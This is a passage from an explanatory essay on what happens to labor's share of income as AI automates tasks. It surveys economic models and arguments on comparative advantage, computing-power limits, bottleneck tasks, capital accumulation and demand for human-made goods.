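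This is a strong argument against a σ well above one. It is weaker evidence that σ was below one, because the Cobb–Douglas formula also produces constant shares. The direct estimates of σ are better evidence for that. The shoe example also leaves out part of the mechanism. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation with no automation after 1950, labor remains a bottleneck and capital's share collapses. A steady share therefore required both a bottleneck and continued automation to relieve it.

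Full automation would remove the bottleneck, and Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to rise toward 100 percent once that happens. Tabarrok would answer that demand, investment and invention respond to prices and profits under any technology, so they should keep protecting labor. Prices would still respond under full automation, but this protection has always reached workers through tasks that machines couldn't do or did at greater cost. Extra spending creates jobs where sellers need people. More capital makes workers more valuable if that capital is of little use without them. A new task raises demand for labor only if people have an advantage at it, and a machine that can learn any task may do the new one from the first day.

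Some economic theory also suggests that these forces need not restore the share, even before full automation. Ray and Mookherjee, in *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, start from the fact that investors can keep buying more machines, but workers can't copy themselves. In their model, automation increases as capital grows, and labor's share approaches zero even when the direction of invention responds to incentives. Real wages could still rise forever. Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022), in *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, find only one form of task technology that makes automation consistent with Kaldor's facts. If they are right, the steady share depended on how the cost of automating happened to vary across tasks, and AI could change that pattern well before it can do every task.

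## What happens to the share if machines can do every task?

Suppose one machine can do exactly one worker's work, whatever that work is. Employers then pay the same for either, so labor's share of income is the same as its share of the combined workforce:

labor share = workers ÷ (workers + machines)

If each worker and each machine adds $60,000 a year to output, the shares look like this:

| Machines | Average wage | Output per worker | Labor share |
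|---|---|---|---|
| One for every two workers | $60,000 | $90,000 | 67% |
| Nine for every worker | $60,000 | $600,000 | 10% |
| Ninety-nine for every worker | $60,000 | $6,000,000 | 1% |

Nobody in this example loses a job or takes a pay cut. Labor's share falls because the number of machines keeps growing and their owners collect $60,000 on each one. The example assumes that land, energy and materials never run short. If they did, each extra machine would add less to output, and wages would fall too.

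Tabarrok's argument from comparative advantage supports the wage column of this table, but not the last column. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, he points out that a highly skilled person who works on an assembly line can't teach at a university at the same time, so a less skilled worker can get the assembly job despite being slower at it. The same trade-off applies to AI systems as long as their number is limited.

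Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The AI is better at both, but it could write ten reports in the time it takes to cook one meal. The person could write only a fifth of a report in the time they take to cook one. The person and the AI's owner therefore both gain if the person cooks and the AI writes. But the AI could cook the person's five meals in half an hour, so nobody will pay the person more per hour than what half an hour of the AI costs. If there were a thousand such systems per person and no other inputs, labor would receive at most 0.05 percent of income.

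Tabarrok also argues that average workers have faced similar competition before. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications brought tens or hundreds of millions more people into their labor market, many of them better at every job, and the pay of low-skilled workers still rose. This is useful evidence about wages but not about labor's share, because the newcomers were also workers and their pay counted toward that share.

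Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs either. Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Tabarrok replies that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, whereas people can use new technology, own the AI systems, and spend the proceeds on things that other people make. Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that good jobs could last if something limits the total amount of AI but doesn't limit people. Such a limit would also protect labor's share. If the number of machines in the table stopped at nine per worker, the share would stop falling at 10 percent.

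### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo reaches similar conclusions without assuming that machines and workers are identical. He divides the work that AI could do, including physical work through robots, into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. The economy can grow without any increase in supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

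As computing power grows, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If AI did only some kinds and left the rest to people, the work done by AI would keep expanding while the work done by people stayed fixed and held back growth. It would then be worthwhile to use some computing power for the people's tasks. This is consistent with trade theory, in which a very large country may make some of every good and set relative prices.

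Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. No wage can exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If replacing a hotel receptionist for a year takes computing power that could produce $50,000 of output elsewhere, no hotel will pay a receptionist more than $50,000 a year. In the long run, each unit of computing power adds a fixed amount to output, so this cap stops rising while the economy keeps growing.

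Labor's share therefore has a ceiling:

computing power needed to replace everyone ÷ (that amount + the economy's actual computing power)

Restrepo puts the economy's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and uses 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so replacing eight billion people would take between 8,000 and 8 million times the current capacity. Computing power would have to double 13 to 23 times before the ceiling on labor's share fell to one half. Restrepo cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would put labor's share extremely close to zero.

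Total wages don't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they must earn at least that much outside the zone. Individual workers can still lose, though. If automation comes from better algorithms rather than more computing power, pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that required it. The argument about total wages fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

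In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation by AI, but going from today's partial automation to full automation could still lower wages. They add that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work contributes.

They also question whether computing power will keep growing. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Graphics chips and similar processors kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Most of the computing behind better language models has come from spending more, which can't continue indefinitely if chips stop getting cheaper. Slower growth in computing power would only delay the fall in labor's share, but if computing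 power stopped growing, the share would settle above zero.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that AI can replace every worker. Sports fans care about human struggle, for example, so even unlimited computing may not replace an athlete. But the researchers concede that this may not matter much for growth, since output can expand without limit once AI does enough kinds of work. Labor's share then depends on whether the economy needs more of the work that remains.

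### The last few percent of tasks

Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is a weak link, so a shortage of any one limits total output however well machines do the rest. In their model, even if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, GDP would rise by only about 18 percent.

Their simulations add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more ideas. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to their estimates of automation and capital's share since 1950, and then change only their assumption about the last few tasks:

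| Last tasks | Capital share | Labor share | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | 100% | 0% | Explosive |
| People always keep some, but ever fewer | About 36% | About 64% | Rises very slowly toward 19% a year |
| People keep 3 percent forever | 0% | 100% | Falls toward 0.5% a year |

In the last row, people do only 3 percent of the tasks but receive almost all the income. The other 97 percent become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the tasks that still need people.

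All three futures start from the same past, and their growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so during that time no one could tell from growth statistics which way labor's share would eventually go. Growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

In the first row, labor's share vanishes for the same reason that growth becomes explosive (it keeps accelerating, far beyond the past rate of 2 percent a year). As long as people do some essential task, the limited supply of human work holds back output and also lets workers earn a large share of income. Once machines can do everything, they can build more machines without waiting for people, and buyers no longer need people for anything. So it would be inconsistent to expect labor's share to vanish while dismissing explosive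 growth on the grounds that human work will always be a bottleneck.

However, labor's share can go to zero without explosive growth, and the reverse is also possible. The first happens in Restrepo's model because he takes the growth of computing power as given and output grows in step with it. When AI also does the science, output grows faster than computing power, but still at a steady rate.

By contrast, economic growth accelerates sharply in Jones and Tonetti's second set of simulations, even if capital's share stays near 36 percent, with people keeping a shrinking set of tasks. These simulations assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, so machines' productivity grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's, instead of 3.6. Economic growth starts at 4.2 percent a year and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite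 before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is a mathematical result, and in reality some physical limit would intervene first. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026), a talk based partly on this work, shows an updated version in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that data from past decades are a poor basis for such forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks at once, whereas real inventors have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. The model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own improvement. It also has no digital workers whose number can grow much faster than the human population. AI may also change how efficiently research produces ideas, which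 the model holds fixed.

Most of these objections imply that people would lose their last tasks sooner, but one of Coey's suggestions could help labor. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but people often work on a task with AI. If people kept working this way on the bottlenecks, better AI would make them more productive.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, choose how much AI will be able to do by 2030 and calculate the consequences, rather than extrapolating from past automation. They don't attach probabilities to their scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent. That would be a larger fall in a few years than the headline US series has shown since 1960, and it would happen well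 before full automation. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out improvements in machines already in use before 2024, which could help sustain labor's share.

### Does capital's share have to reach 100 percent?

In the Economic Forces newsletter essay *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that capital's share of income could rise a long way and then stop. He thinks it can reach 100 percent only if machines become perfect substitutes for people and make labor worthless, or if capital grows without limit while workers still earn something.

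Albrecht is wrong about perfect substitutes. The machines in the table at the start of this section are perfect substitutes, yet the wage never falls, and labor's share depends on how many machines there are. Albrecht says firms would switch entirely to robots if a robot did a job 1 percent more cheaply. But a worker could keep the job by accepting 1 percent less, so pay would approach zero only if the cost of using the robot did.

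His argument that capital won't accumulate without limit is better. People invest only if the return covers the loss in value of their machines plus some reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better. If it loses 30 percent a year, investors need a return of about 33 percent, no matter how many machines already exist. Once the return drops below that, capital stops accumulating, and its share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

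Robots that build robots might achieve even a 33 percent return. A robot would do so if it could build a copy of itself, including the materials, in less than three years. Obsolescence is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an old machine loses value when the same money buys a better one. The total work that machines can do may therefore keep growing while their owners write off the old ones.

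Scarce land, energy or materials would be harder to overcome. If they limited the number of machines, labor's share would stay above zero. Workers might not benefit much, since the owners of the scarce resources would take part of the income and wages could fall.

### Will people still pay for human work?

Some goods are human-intrinsic, which means that their value depends on a person having made or performed them. A live concert is an example, even if a robot could play the same notes. Trammell asks whether such goods could keep labor's share high in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He starts with a formula for how much satisfaction a person gets from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human work:

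satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can never add more than 1. A person with these tastes could live very well without human work. Even so, labor's share of spending approaches 100 percent as machine-made goods become plentiful. If the amount of human work stays at one unit per person, the formula gives these results:

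| Machine-made goods per person | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

The price of a good depends on how much satisfaction one more unit would bring. Someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food gains almost nothing from doubling it and would rather have a concert ticket. Machine-made goods therefore become so cheap that people spend nearly all their money on concert tickets.

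Most growth models miss this possibility because they treat output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into machines. If machines can build machines without human help, their number could grow explosively while concerts remain scarce and labor's share rises toward 100 percent.

Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall toward zero. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 applying the same formula to songs. They would have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and that singers would then earn nearly all income. Instead, inventors created cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Advanced AI could invent new goods much faster than people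 have.

Time is another obstacle. A concert takes up an evening, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more enjoyment by going, so they might eventually turn down even a free ticket. Appetite is limited too, and every meal from a human cook replaces one that a machine might have made better.

Other things will also stay scarce or valuable without human work. The supply of natural beaches can't grow. Countries in military competition may keep buying weapons however many they have. Some rich people would rather own more companies than hire more entertainers.

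Trammell also uses Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of the decline in the US labor share. Hubmer found two trends that should have protected labor's share: capital goods became cheaper relative to consumer goods, and richer households spent a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. The share fell anyway, which Hubmer attributes to new technology that made capital useful in more ways.

The households Hubmer studied may have bought labor-intensive services, such as nursing and teaching, mainly because machines couldn't provide them. If so, his evidence leads us to overestimate how much rich people would spend on human work after full automation, and Trammell's case is stronger than it looks. But if superstar firms or accounting changes caused much of the decline in labor's share, technology contributed less to it than Hubmer concludes.

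Trammell describes his case as "a collection of arguments of varying rigor" and accepts that people may always prefer to watch other people play chess or football. But wages in US arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of GDP, so human-intrinsic goods would have to become a far larger part of the economy to support anything like today's labor share. Most of the income might also go to a few stars, in which case labor's share could remain substantial while a typical worker's pay became tiny relative to the economy.
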